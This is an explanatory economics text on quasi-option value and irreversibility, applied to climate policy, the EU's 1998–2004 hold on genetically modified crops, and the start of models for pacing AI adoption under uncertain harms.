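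Pindyck then changes the decay rate and the range of possible harm. The table gives his results in billions of dollars, with the quasi-option values calculated from his formula. Rounding makes some margins differ by 0.001 from the difference between the columns.

| Assumptions | Value of acting now | Loss from delay without learning | Quasi-option value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
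| 2% decay, harm of $10 or $30 | 0.500 | 0.165 | 0.251 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| 1% decay, harm of $10 or $30 | 1.000 | 0.330 | 0.168 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| 2% decay, harm of $0 or $40 | 0.500 | 0.165 | 0.670 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| 1% decay, harm of $0 or $40 | 1.000 | 0.330 | 0.670 | Wait, by 0.341 |

Halving the decay rate makes the damage harder to reverse, and acting now becomes the better choice. Pindyck notes that a 2 per cent rate is too low for acid in lakes and too high for greenhouse gases, for which he considers 0.5 per cent closer to the consensus. At 0.5 per cent, his formula favors acting now by about $0.33 billion.

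In this example, however, the formula treats slower decay exactly like a rise in the annual harm, because a pollutant that lasts longer does more harm per ton. If the decay rate were halved and the policy's cost rose in the same proportion as its benefit, from $2 billion to $2.4 billion, waiting would still be worth $0.104 billion more than acting now. Damage in the example is proportional to the amount of pollutant, so the tons already in the air do not affect whether further cuts are worthwhile. Persistence therefore makes early action more valuable here but gives it no option value.

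### The good news principle

Widening the range of harm from $10–$30 to $0–$40 leaves the average at $20 but raises the advantage of waiting almost sixfold. Pindyck explains this with a "good news principle". A planner who acts now regrets it only if the harm proves low, because she has then spent $2 billion on a policy worth less than that, and the wider range increases her loss. If the harm proves high, she will have adopted the policy by year ten whether or not she waited, so the severity of the bad outcome does not affect the comparison.

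This conclusion is surprising, since people mainly fear the bad outcome, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that the average harm stays the same, so any rise in the high figure comes with an equal fall in the low one. If the high figure instead rises from $30 to $40 while the low one stays at $10, the average future harm rises to $25. Reworking Pindyck's calculation with these figures makes acting now better by about $0.065 billion.

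The other assumption is that bad news still leaves the planner time to act. In Pindyck's formula, a planner who learns in year ten that the harm is $30 can stop all further emissions and obtain the full benefit of stopping from that date. Suppose instead that, when the harm is high, there is some chance that it becomes permanent by year ten unless the policy is adopted today, and that the policy can then no longer prevent any of it. Whenever this happens, waiting loses the $1.75 billion gain. Acting now is better if the chance is above about 15 per cent, which is about 7 per cent overall because high harm is itself only 50 per cent likely. With the wider range of harm, the 15 per cent threshold rises to about 50 per cent, because the good news is worth more.

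If the bad outcome can become irreversible before the decision date, its severity does affect when to act. In the original example, acting now becomes better than waiting if it prevents an additional loss that waiting would not, and the expected present value of that loss is above $0.087 billion. A 1 per cent chance of losing $9 billion would be enough.

### Recovering part of the cost

Waiting also loses much of its advantage if the planner can undo the policy cheaply. Pindyck supposes that the planner can cancel it in year ten and recover a share of the $2 billion. If 90 per cent is recoverable, adopting the policy now and cancelling it if the harm proves low is worth $0.098 billion more than waiting. The two options break even when the share is about 75 per cent. Below 62.5 per cent, the planner would keep the policy even if the harm proved low, because continuing to prevent the pollution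 is worth more than the money recovered.

The recoverable part of a policy's cost is spending that would stop if the policy were reversed. A company that pays more for cleaner fuel can go back to the cheaper kind, for example, but one that has scrapped its machines cannot get them back. Pindyck adds that companies and consumers who think the policy might be reversed will probably postpone some investments until they know whether it will be. This raises the recoverable share, but presumably also means the policy cuts less pollution in the meantime.

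The planner also need not cut everything at once. In another version, each additional ton costs more to eliminate, starting at $4,000 for a permanent cut of one ton a year. If she must make her whole cut at a single date, waiting is better by $0.068 billion. If the first ton costs $1,000 instead, acting now is better by $0.076 billion.

Requiring the planner to choose a single date overstates the case for waiting. If she can make some cuts now and others later, with the later cuts starting where the earlier ones stopped, Pindyck's figures imply that she should immediately make every cut that costs less than about $6,200 a ton and decide on the rest in year ten. If the first ton costs $4,000 to cut, she would cut about 56,000 of the 300,000 tons now. That plan is worth about $0.34 billion, compared with $0.30 billion for waiting and $0.23 billion for making all the cuts today.

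Pindyck also solves a version where the planner can adopt the policy at any time, the pollutant never decays and new information keeps arriving. Under his central assumptions, she should wait until the expected benefits are more than twice the cost. When the stock of pollutant is large, most of this margin comes from uncertainty about how much harm the pollutant does, because further emissions increase the stock by only a small proportion. But harm in his model changes by small random steps, so the planner never faces a sudden loss while she waits.

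### Should a planner who expects to learn cut more now?

Economists had already begun to ask whether the prospect of better information justifies stronger climate policy. The answer depends partly on a theorem Larry Epstein published in 1980, which applies to choices that vary by degree, such as how many tons to emit.

Epstein's condition concerns what a ton emitted today will cost the planner later, after she has received a message and formed a belief about the damage. Better information spreads her possible beliefs more widely around the same average. If the cost of the earlier ton, averaged over these beliefs, is higher than its cost at the average belief, a planner who expects to learn should emit less now. If it is lower, she should emit more. Mathematically, the effect of slightly higher emissions today on her later value must be a concave function of her beliefs in the first case and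 a convex function in the second.

The wild tract example satisfies the condition for restraint. If the planner comes to think that the good outcome has a probability above 4/9, she loses nothing by having already developed the land, because she would have developed it anyway. Below 4/9, her loss grows as the probability she assigns falls. Spreading out her beliefs therefore raises her average loss, so she should develop less.

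A small invented example shows that emissions can give the opposite result. In each of two periods, emitting x units brings a benefit of 60x − x²/2, so a country that ignored the climate would emit 60 units in each. The damage is (θ/2) × S², where S is total emissions over both periods. There is a 90 per cent chance that θ is 0 and warming is harmless, and a 10 per cent chance that θ is 10. The table shows the best plan under three assumptions.

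| What happens before the second period | Emissions now | Later emissions if warming is harmless | Later emissions if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner learns nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| She learns θ but cannot remove gases | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| She learns θ and can remove gases, at a rising cost | 50 | 60 | −40 |

A planner who expects to learn emits 30 now, more than the 20 she would emit otherwise. She knows she can stop emitting if warming proves harmful, which limits total emissions and so reduces the damage that each of today's units will do. If she could also remove the gases later, she would emit 50. So in this example irreversibility is a reason to cut more now, and the prospect of learning is a reason to cut less. Arrow and Fisher's model did not have this second effect, because learning gave their planner no comparable way to limit the damage from land she had already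 developed.

The example also shows why Epstein's theorem may not settle the question. For moderate values of θ, the planner responds to higher damage by cutting her later emissions, so the harm done by an earlier unit rises more and more slowly. Once later emissions reach zero, she cannot cut further, and the harm rises faster again. Because the curve bends both ways, neither of Epstein's conditions holds throughout.

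Ulph and Ulph found in *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning* (1997) that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither condition. They were responding to a view they thought common among climate policy advisers, that the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry justifies stronger action now when better information is on its way. They derived their own condition under which the prospect of better information does justify stronger action, then added uncertainty and learning to an existing numerical model of the climate and the economy. For most of the values they tried, the planner should cut emissions less now if she expects to learn about the damage than if she does not.

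Their result is compatible with irreversible emissions having option value. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy*, the irreversibility of climate change adds option value to early action as long as there is some chance that it will later constrain the planner. In the invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance that she would want to remove gases and be unable to. The paper also treats spending on abatement technology as irreversible, and finds that this reduces the effect of the option value on policy.

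In two 1996 papers, Charles Kolstad stressed the sunk cost of abatement. If damage proves small, a country that has invested heavily is stuck with equipment it does not need, which is a reason to invest less at first. Part of the disagreement over sunk costs is about definitions. According to Narain and Fisher, Kolstad counted capital as sunk if it wears out slowly. Narain and Fisher consider it sunk only if its owner cannot convert it to another use, since equipment can last for decades and still be easy to sell.

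### Risk preferences and the reply of Narain, Hanemann and Fisher

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich argued in 2000 that the answer depends on people's attitudes to risk. They offered an economic interpretation of the precautionary principle, the legal idea that scientific doubt is no reason to put off protection. They compared risk aversion with prudence, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. For small risks, they found that expecting better information should lead people to take less risk today if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, and more risk otherwise. In the most common model of preferences, this means a planner who expects to learn should be more cautious now if her coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1, and less cautious if it is above 1. Climate economists often assume a coefficient above 1.

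Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the effect holds more widely than this literature suggested. They first argue that the conditions Gollier and his co-authors had presented as necessary and sufficient are not necessary, because they rely on Epstein's theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. A planner whose preferences don't meet the conditions may still choose more flexibility when she expects to learn.

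They also argued that Epstein had misread one of his own examples. A company chooses how much capital to install before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. Epstein found that the prospect of learning the price sometimes raises the best amount of capital and sometimes lowers it, and concluded that the irreversibility effect fails. Narain and colleagues measured the company's flexibility by the range of output it can still produce. Less capital allows a wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and more capital does if they cannot. In both cases the prospect of learning the price moves the company toward the more flexible amount, so the effect holds.

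They accept two exceptions. One requires benefits to rise and fall in a way that economists rarely assume. In the other, a person who is reluctant to shift consumption between periods may save less when she expects to learn the return on her savings, even though saving more would leave her more choices. In the usual model, one number represents both this reluctance and risk aversion, so nobody can tell which is responsible. Narain and colleagues simulated a more general model that separates them. The irreversibility effect failed only when people were reluctant to shift consumption, whether their risk aversion was high or low. This supports Kolstad over Gollier and his co-authors, because Kolstad had argued that the effect is distinct from risk aversion.

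Narain and colleagues call the exception for saving a special case that is probably unimportant in practice. This is less convincing for climate policy, which asks people to give up consumption now for people living much later, a shift that economists often assume people are very reluctant to make. They also do not discuss Ulph and Ulph's model. In the invented example, every unit emitted now raises the lowest total that the planner can still reach, so the flexible choice is to emit less. Yet a planner who expects to learn emits more, which is a violation by Narain and colleagues' own definition. Their argument supports the effect for many investment decisions, but it does not show that governments should cut emissions faster because they expect to learn more.

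### Tipping points that policy can prevent

In most of these models, damage grows smoothly and the planner can always respond to bad news. Some parts of the climate may instead have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change reinforces itself and carries a system into a different state. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), if the Amazon rainforest turned into something like savannah, it could not viably recover for several centuries, even if temperatures returned to current levels. Where reversal is possible, it may be expensive. *Costs of reversing climate change multiply after a tipping point* quotes a warning, based on simplified mathematical models, that reversing the change costs much more than preventing it.

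The good news principle fails in this situation, but only if policy can affect whether the system tips. In the extension of Pindyck's example above, a 15 per cent chance of permanent harm made acting now about as good as waiting, because acting now prevented the harm. If the same harm would become permanent whatever the planner did, a policy adopted today would be partly wasted, and waiting would be better by $0.187 billion. Narain and Fisher criticize Kolstad, and also Ulph and Ulph, for treating the risk of catastrophe as beyond the control of policy, when the chance of severe damage depends on how much gas people emit.

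In Narain and Fisher's own model, the chance of a catastrophe can rise with the stock of gases. The later version, *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000), finds that making abatement capital harder to convert back into consumption leaves the best long-run rate of investment unchanged, while making the pollutant more persistent raises it. Under certain conditions, both results hold when emissions affect the risk. However, their planner never learns anything, so she cannot come to regret an investment after good news. The possibility of that regret is the main reason for delay in Pindyck's example. Narain and Fisher also acknowledge that for greenhouse gases the long-run rate matters less than how soon and how strictly to act.

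Later models estimate the value of prevention. Many report the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more ton, which also indicates how high a carbon tax should be. Lemoine, in *Optimal Policy in a Tipping Climate*, finds that the possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. *Costly tipping points*, a commentary by a co-author of one estimate, calls a 25 per cent rise in the social cost of carbon from tipping points a "probable underestimate" and gives a 10 per cent chance that they more than double it.

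The threat can also change policy abruptly. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) proves that a group of cooperating regions should cut its emissions by a distinct step when it becomes exposed to a tipping threshold. In the model in *Carbon, Natural Capital and the Option Values of Climate Policies* (Edenhofer and Franks, 2026), the chance of entering a high-damage state depends on both atmospheric carbon and the condition of ecosystems, so the right carbon price includes a markup for the risk of tipping.

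Waiting could still be right if it revealed the threshold in time. But part of this information comes only from warming the planet, a form of learning by doing. Lemoine's policymaker learns where the threshold is by watching how the climate responds in each period. In a model by Wiskich (2019), learning that the climate has not tipped lowers the best carbon tax. Gerlagh and Liski (2016) similarly find that the carbon price should grow more slowly than the economy once warming has been large enough to trigger disasters but none has happened. The absence of a disaster is reassuring only about temperatures the planet has already reached. In Wiskich's model, tipping can happen whenever the temperature reaches a new maximum, so a planner who relies on this information may find the threshold by crossing it.

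Scientists also look for warnings that appear before a system crosses a threshold. The most common methods search for critical slowing down, in which a system near its threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on how useful such warnings are, points out that an action with benefits and no drawbacks is justified without an early warning.

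Finding a threshold early may be worth less than expected. *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026) studies tipping points to which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. This uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon by 12 to 50 per cent relative to its value under complete information. Early discovery reduces that premium by only 9 per cent, and Titton concludes that cutting emissions in the coming decades is crucial. The result depends on the paper's scenarios and economic model, but it weakens the argument for waiting to learn more about tipping points.

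*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the choice between acting now and waiting. In its model, a planner decides in every period how much to emit and how much to spend on research into clean technology. At an unpredictable time, she learns how bad the damage from high temperatures would be, and she is more likely to learn this as the world warms. She also guards against the possibility that her models and probabilities are wrong. The best policy includes a substantial response from the start, and some parts of it become stronger after she learns how bad the damage would be.

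More uncertainty about whether the research will succeed can lead her to spend more on it. Her dislike of uncertainty makes the investment less attractive, but it also makes her value a breakthrough highly, because a breakthrough would end emissions from production and remove a large source of uncertainty. When her dislike of uncertainty is extreme, the first effect is stronger and she invests less. Barnett and colleagues present these figures to illustrate the mechanisms, since the model is too simplified for a full calibration.

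## Europe's delay of genetically modified crops

From late 1998 until May 2004, the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops for planting or import. Breeders make these crops by inserting genes, often from a bacterium, to add useful traits such as insect resistance. American farmers began planting them commercially in 1996. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No EU law stopped the approvals. The delay was in effect a hold, a temporary stop to an activity, meant to be lifted or made permanent once evidence arrives.

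According to Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, the possibility of irreversible costs was one of the main arguments for blocking approvals of genetically modified crops. For example, breeders had developed sugar beet varieties that survive glyphosate, a weedkiller that kills almost every other plant, so a farmer could spray the whole field and leave only the crop. But sugar beet can cross with wild beets, and its pollen could pass the resistance gene to weeds. A farmer who stops growing the crop can use the leftover fertilizer on something else, but cannot remove a gene that has spread.

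A harm can be economically irreversible even if it is biologically reversible. *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, by Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, gives the example of Bt maize, which makes its own insecticide. Insects may become resistant to the insecticide, then lose their resistance some years after farmers stop using it. If the costs of the resistant period can't be recovered, there is still a reason to wait before adopting the maize. In the paper's hypothetical example, adopting the maize at once is worth €60, and waiting a year for news about prices is worth €171.

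### The hurdle for an irreversible decision

The studies of Europe's hold rely on a rule from the theory of business investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company can pay a cost I, which it cannot recover, for a project worth V. The value V changes at random, and the company can invest whenever it likes. The conventional rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. Dixit and Pindyck's rule is to invest only when V reaches

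V* = β/(β − 1) × I

where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on three quantities:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate on a safe investment. The payout rate δ is the yearly return that the company gets only if it has invested, as a fraction of the project's value, like the dividend on a stock. The volatility σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year. The factor β/(β − 1) is the hurdle rate, or how many dollars of benefit the project must offer for each dollar of irreversible cost.

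The rule balances the larger gain from investing at a higher value against the delay and the risk of never reaching that value. In this model, a dollar received when the value first climbs from V to V* is worth (V/V*)^β dollars today. If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent, β is 2 and the hurdle is twice the cost. Suppose a project costs 100 and is now worth 100, so investing today gains nothing. A plan to invest when the value reaches 150 is worth (100/150)² × 50, or about 22. Waiting for 200 is worth (100/200)² × 100 = 25, and waiting for 300 is worth about 22, so 200 is the best target. Even if the project were already worth 150, waiting for 200 would be worth about 56, compared with a gain of 50 from investing at once.

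The table shows how the hurdle responds to each quantity, with the interest rate at 4 per cent throughout.

| Payout rate | Volatility | β | Hurdle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | No limit | 1.00 |
| 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 2% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Greater volatility raises the hurdle because the company can learn more by waiting. A higher payout rate lowers it because the company gives up more each year it waits.

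### What harm would justify the hold on sugar beet?

A regulator deciding whether to release a crop is in a similar position to the company. Releasing it brings benefits that stop if farmers stop growing it (W), such as higher yields and cheaper weed control. It may also cause irreversible harm (I) and bring irreversible benefits (R), such as avoiding lasting damage from the pesticides that the crop replaces. The regulator should approve the crop only if W exceeds the hurdle rate multiplied by (I − R).

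The difficulty is that nobody could estimate I. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, therefore turned the rule around. They estimated everything else and solved for the largest irreversible harm that the EU should tolerate:

I* = R + W ÷ (hurdle rate)

They estimated W with a model of the world sugar market. They assumed that European farmers would adopt the new beet half as fast as American farmers had adopted glyphosate-tolerant soybeans, and that it would cover at most 75 per cent of the beet area. They calculated the hurdle rates from the growth and fluctuation of sugar beet profits in each country between 1973 and 1995. For R they counted savings in pesticide and diesel, which came to only €1.59 a hectare per year. The table gives some of their results.

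| | Reversible benefit (€ per hectare per year) | Hurdle rate | Tolerable harm (€ per hectare per year) | Tolerable harm (€ per household per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 179 | 1.25 | 145 | 1.09 |
| Germany | 179 | 1.36 | 134 | 0.75 |
| United Kingdom | 127 | 1.76 | 74 | 0.24 |
| Spain | 252 | 2.10 | 121 | 0.48 |
| Finland | 251 | 3.69 | 69 | 0.46 |
| EU average | 199 | 1.67 | 121 | 0.69 |

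Spain and Finland would gain almost the same amount per hectare, but Finland should tolerate only a little more than half as much harm as Spain because profits from its beet were less predictable. The tolerable harm for the whole EU was €103 million a year. Demont and colleagues concluded that the hold was correct if the average household valued the possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more. The hold would cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits. The journal version, *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet* (2004), also gives the €1 and €169 million figures.

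The threshold of €1 depends only partly on the value of waiting. With a hurdle rate of 1, as in a conventional study, the tolerable harm would be about €1.14 per household. The average hurdle rate of 1.67 lowers it to €0.69. Demont and colleagues also calculated a hurdle rate for the EU as a single decision-maker, whose total profits fluctuate less than those of each country. That rate was 1.04, which gives a threshold of €1.10. All three thresholds are close to €1, and no survey could measure people's concern about a possible loss of wild plants precisely enough to choose between them. The decision depended on whether households valued avoiding the harm at more or less than about €1, which the study did not measure.

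The hurdle accounts only for uncertainty about farmers' benefits, whereas governments were worried about uncertainty over the harm. Demont and colleagues described the irreversible harm as highly uncertain, but their model assumes it is known. The planner in the model therefore waits to find out whether sugar beet will be profitable, and learns nothing about pollen or weeds. If research during the hold could also reveal the size of the harm, waiting would be worth more than the hurdle implies.

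In their later chapter, Demont and colleagues used the same figures to argue for the crop. The harm that the EU should tolerate, €121 a hectare, is 76 times the €1.59 they estimated as the irreversible benefit of using less pesticide and diesel. They doubted that the harm could be so much greater than the benefit, since both figures cover effects on the environment and wildlife. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the benefit comes from a modest change in spraying, whereas the feared harm includes a gene spreading among weeds, a different process whose effects need not be of similar size.

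The chapter points out that each euro of irreversible benefit cancels a full euro of irreversible harm, whereas a euro of reversible benefit counts for less because it must be divided by the hurdle rate. In one example, a farmer must spend €1,600 on equipment to grow the new beet. Investing now is worth €400, and waiting a year to learn the price of beet is worth €636. A grant of €500 that the farmer never has to repay raises these values to €900 and €864, so the farmer should invest at once.

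### Later estimates for maize

Wesseler and colleagues applied the same method to two kinds of GM maize, Bt and herbicide-tolerant. For Bt maize, the tolerable harm ranged from about €2 million a year in Portugal to €54 million in France. For herbicide-tolerant maize, it ranged from about €20,000 in Belgium to €26 million in France. In every country it was below €1 a year per person. Farming subsidies raised the estimates, since the potential gains were 40 to 50 per cent lower without them.

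Wesseler and colleagues call this a dilemma for decision-makers. In their model, a few maize growers receive all the benefits while the whole population would bear the irreversible harm, so the tolerable harm is large per farm but tiny per person. They cite a survey of several countries to support the view that consumers would pay more than €1 a year to avoid GM maize. But people who do not want to eat GM food can buy something else if shops label it, so what they would pay to avoid it does not measure the value they put on avoiding irreversible harm in the countryside. The amount may also reflect concern about GM crops in general, in which case comparing all of it with the threshold for each crop counts the same concern several times.

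Wesseler and colleagues estimate that over around five years, Spain gained about €135 million by introducing Bt maize early, while France gave up about €310 million. Only part of the French loss can be due to the EU's hold on new approvals, because the EU had approved Bt maize for planting before the hold began, and French farmers still grew very little of it. The yield figures also came from a trial at one French site in 2004. Wesseler and colleagues nevertheless judge that postponing approvals until the EU had its labelling and tracing rules was wise, though costly, because the rules partly compensated people who were concerned about the crops.

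### Real-option value and quasi-option value

Demont and colleagues described the value of being able to postpone a decision as similar to quasi-option value. Whether the two are the same had been disputed since 1997, when Fisher argued that they are formally equivalent. He rewrote Dixit and Pindyck's model in the notation of the wild tract model and obtained the formula for quasi-option value. He thought this gave environmental economists a "license" to use the much larger body of results on investment and financial options.

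The two values differ in the example from the first section. Quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the news and waiting without it, which is 32. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference between being able to postpone and having to decide now or never. A planner who had to decide now would develop, so this option value is the net gain from waiting rather than developing now, which is 22.

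In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2005) identified flaws in Fisher's proof and explained why the two values differ. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into quasi-option value and a "postponement value", the gain or loss from delay without learning. In the example, a planner who waits without learning gets 28 instead of 38, so the postponement value is −10. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 32 gives Dixit and Pindyck's value of 22. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) responded to an earlier draft of Mensink and Requate's paper and traced the disagreement to assumptions about the uninformed planner's first-period choice. Fisher had implicitly assumed that she would not develop, while Mensink and Requate had assumed that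 she would.

The two values are equal in some cases. If the good outcome in the example had a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6, an uninformed planner would never develop and would get 0, while one who waits for the information would get 30 on average, so both option values would be 30. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher accepted in 2005 that the two are equal only in special cases. The paper also applies both formulas to Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory, where the value of being able to postpone the investment is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227.

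The difference matters when people use a hurdle rate to measure what they would learn by waiting. In the last row of the hurdle table, volatility is zero, so there is nothing to learn. The hurdle is still 2, because the project's value grows by 2 per cent a year while its cost stays the same, which makes waiting worthwhile. The third row has the same hurdle, but there all of the value of waiting comes from uncertainty. Demont and colleagues estimated their hurdles from both the growth and the fluctuation of farm profits, so one cannot tell from a hurdle of 1.67 how much of the case for delay came from the prospect of learning.

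Traeger considers Dixit and Pindyck's option value a simpler guide to decisions, since a planner should postpone whenever it is positive. He thinks quasi-option value is more useful for explaining the trade-off, because it separates the benefit of learning from the loss caused by delay. A regulator who wants to know whether research during a hold is worthwhile needs the quasi-option value.

### What Europe learned during the hold

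Many of the sugar beet studies that Demont and colleagues reviewed suggested that field trials could not predict what would happen once ordinary farmers grew the crop. If so, some information could come only from learning by doing, which a complete ban would have prevented. But farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina were already growing GM crops on a large scale, so Europe could learn from their experience without taking the same risk.

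A 1999 laboratory study suggested that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, but by 2001 field research had found that the most widely grown types posed a negligible risk to the butterfly's population. In 2000, farmers in Delaware found a weed that glyphosate no longer killed, and resistant weeds later became a serious problem across much of the United States. However, Europeans could not learn from American fields how their own wild beets would respond.

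Britain also ran its own trials. Researchers split about 200 fields of sugar and fodder beet, maize and spring oilseed rape in two, and planted one half with a GM herbicide-tolerant variety and the other with a conventional one. They reported in October 2003 that the GM halves of the beet and rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects, while the GM maize had more weeds and insects than the conventional maize. The weedkillers caused these differences, not the inserted genes.

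The trials were a small-scale form of learning by doing, and they changed decisions. In March 2004 the British government opposed growing the GM beet and rape but accepted the maize on certain conditions. The results also complicate Demont and colleagues' estimate for sugar beet, which counted lower pesticide use as a benefit to wildlife. The trials suggested that killing weeds more thoroughly could itself harm wildlife on farms. Much of this harm is probably reversible, since farmers could go back to their earlier weedkillers, although the store of weed seeds in the soil would take time to recover.

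### The precautionary principle

European governments justified the delay with the precautionary principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The EU's founding treaties make precaution a basis of its environmental policy.

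This version of the precautionary principle rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not specify how much protection regulators should provide or for how long. In February 2000 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, published guidance that addressed some of these questions. It said that precautionary measures should be proportionate and should take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. It also said that regulators should review the measures as new scientific data arrived and could require someone to produce the evidence. These last two provisions resemble the conditions for quasi-option value.

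A much stronger version would forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters prove it safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that this version gives no guidance, because forbidding something can also cause harm. A ban on GM crops might leave farmers using more dangerous pesticides, for example, so this version would forbid the ban as well as the crops.

Sunstein's 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* draws on Arrow and Fisher's work to propose a narrower principle for irreversible harm. When regulators are uncertain about such a harm and expect to learn more, they should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open. They should weigh that premium against the seriousness of the harm and remember that precautions can also be irreversible, as with the sunk costs of climate policy. In the sugar beet study, the hurdle rate limits the premium.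 At a hurdle rate of 1.67, the EU should approve the crop only if its reversible benefits exceed the net irreversible harm by more than 67 per cent.

Under Sunstein's version of the argument, a critic of the hold has to show that the premium was too high, that waiting would reveal too little, or that the hold would not end when the evidence justified ending it. Showing that GM crops were probably safe is not enough, because the argument for waiting applies even when development looks better on average.

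### How hard the hold was to lift

Demont and colleagues assumed that the EU could lift the hold at almost any time. The EU met the five governments' condition in 2003 by adopting new rules on labelling and tracing, and it formally lifted the hold in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a Bt sweetcorn for food. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the hold had caused undue delay.

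Imports increased, but planting did not. National governments were usually too divided to approve or reject a crop, which left the decision to the Commission. It approved a GM potato for industrial starch in 2010, but an EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not followed the correct procedure. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the planting of crops that the EU has approved, and more than half did so that year. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, mostly in Spain. It is a Bt maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the hold began.

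A planner who doubts that she can lift a hold should value waiting less. In the first section's example, waiting is worth 60 because the planner develops the tract whenever the news is good. If she can do so only with probability q, waiting is worth 60q. Developing now is worth 38, so she should wait only if q is above about 63 per cent. If the hold has an even chance of continuing after good news, she should develop now instead of waiting, although the uncertainty and the harm are the same.

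The same arithmetic may exaggerate the cost of Europe's delay. The studies count lost profits as that cost, but governments that kept refusing the crops may have been doing what their voters wanted. If the average household would pay more than about €1 a year to keep GM sugar beet out of the countryside, a permanent refusal is correct by the studies' own rule. Nobody properly measured what households would pay, so it is hard to tell how much of the long refusal was a considered decision and how much was a delay that governments found easier to continue than to end.

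The EU eventually relaxed its rules for some newer crops. New genomic techniques, such as gene editing, can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM rules applied to plants made this way. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. The text exempts plants from most GM rules if their changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding. The exemption does not cover plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides, the two traits in the studies of sugar beet and maize.

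## Whether to delay the adoption of AI until its harms are understood

While Europe held back GM crops, it could watch what happened on American farms. Governments had no such comparison when ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, and some experts hoped that a slower rollout would give people time to identify dangers and write rules. Economists then began to model how fast society should adopt AI while its harms are uncertain. Their conclusions differ mainly because some assume that people learn about the harms by waiting, while others assume that people learn by adopting AI. Freeman, and Miller and Lad, drew the same distinction for wild land in 1984.

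### If information comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to AI, which improves faster. A "disaster" may happen, in which AI turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. A sector using AI when the disaster happens may be unable to switch back. In their example, secondary schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

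The planner does not know whether a disaster is coming, and she grows more optimistic with every year that passes without one. This is learning by waiting, because the news arrives at the same rate however many sectors use AI. Before any disaster, she should let a sector use AI only if

N − O > p × η × [O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1) × N/(r − g_N)]

N is the sector's annual output with AI, and O is its output with the old technology. The probability that the disaster arrives this year is p, and η is the probability that the sector then cannot switch back. The discount rate is r, the old and new technologies improve at rates g_O and g_N, and d is the annual damage as a multiple of AI output. The left side is this year's gain. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which AI's damage exceeds its output.

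Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and an average wait of 20 years if it does, so the chance of one in the first year is about 1 per cent. After a disaster, half of the sectors using AI could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and AI starts out equally productive. The table gives the best adoption path, calculated from their formula, for two speeds of AI progress.

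| | AI improves 2.6% a year | AI improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of sectors have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

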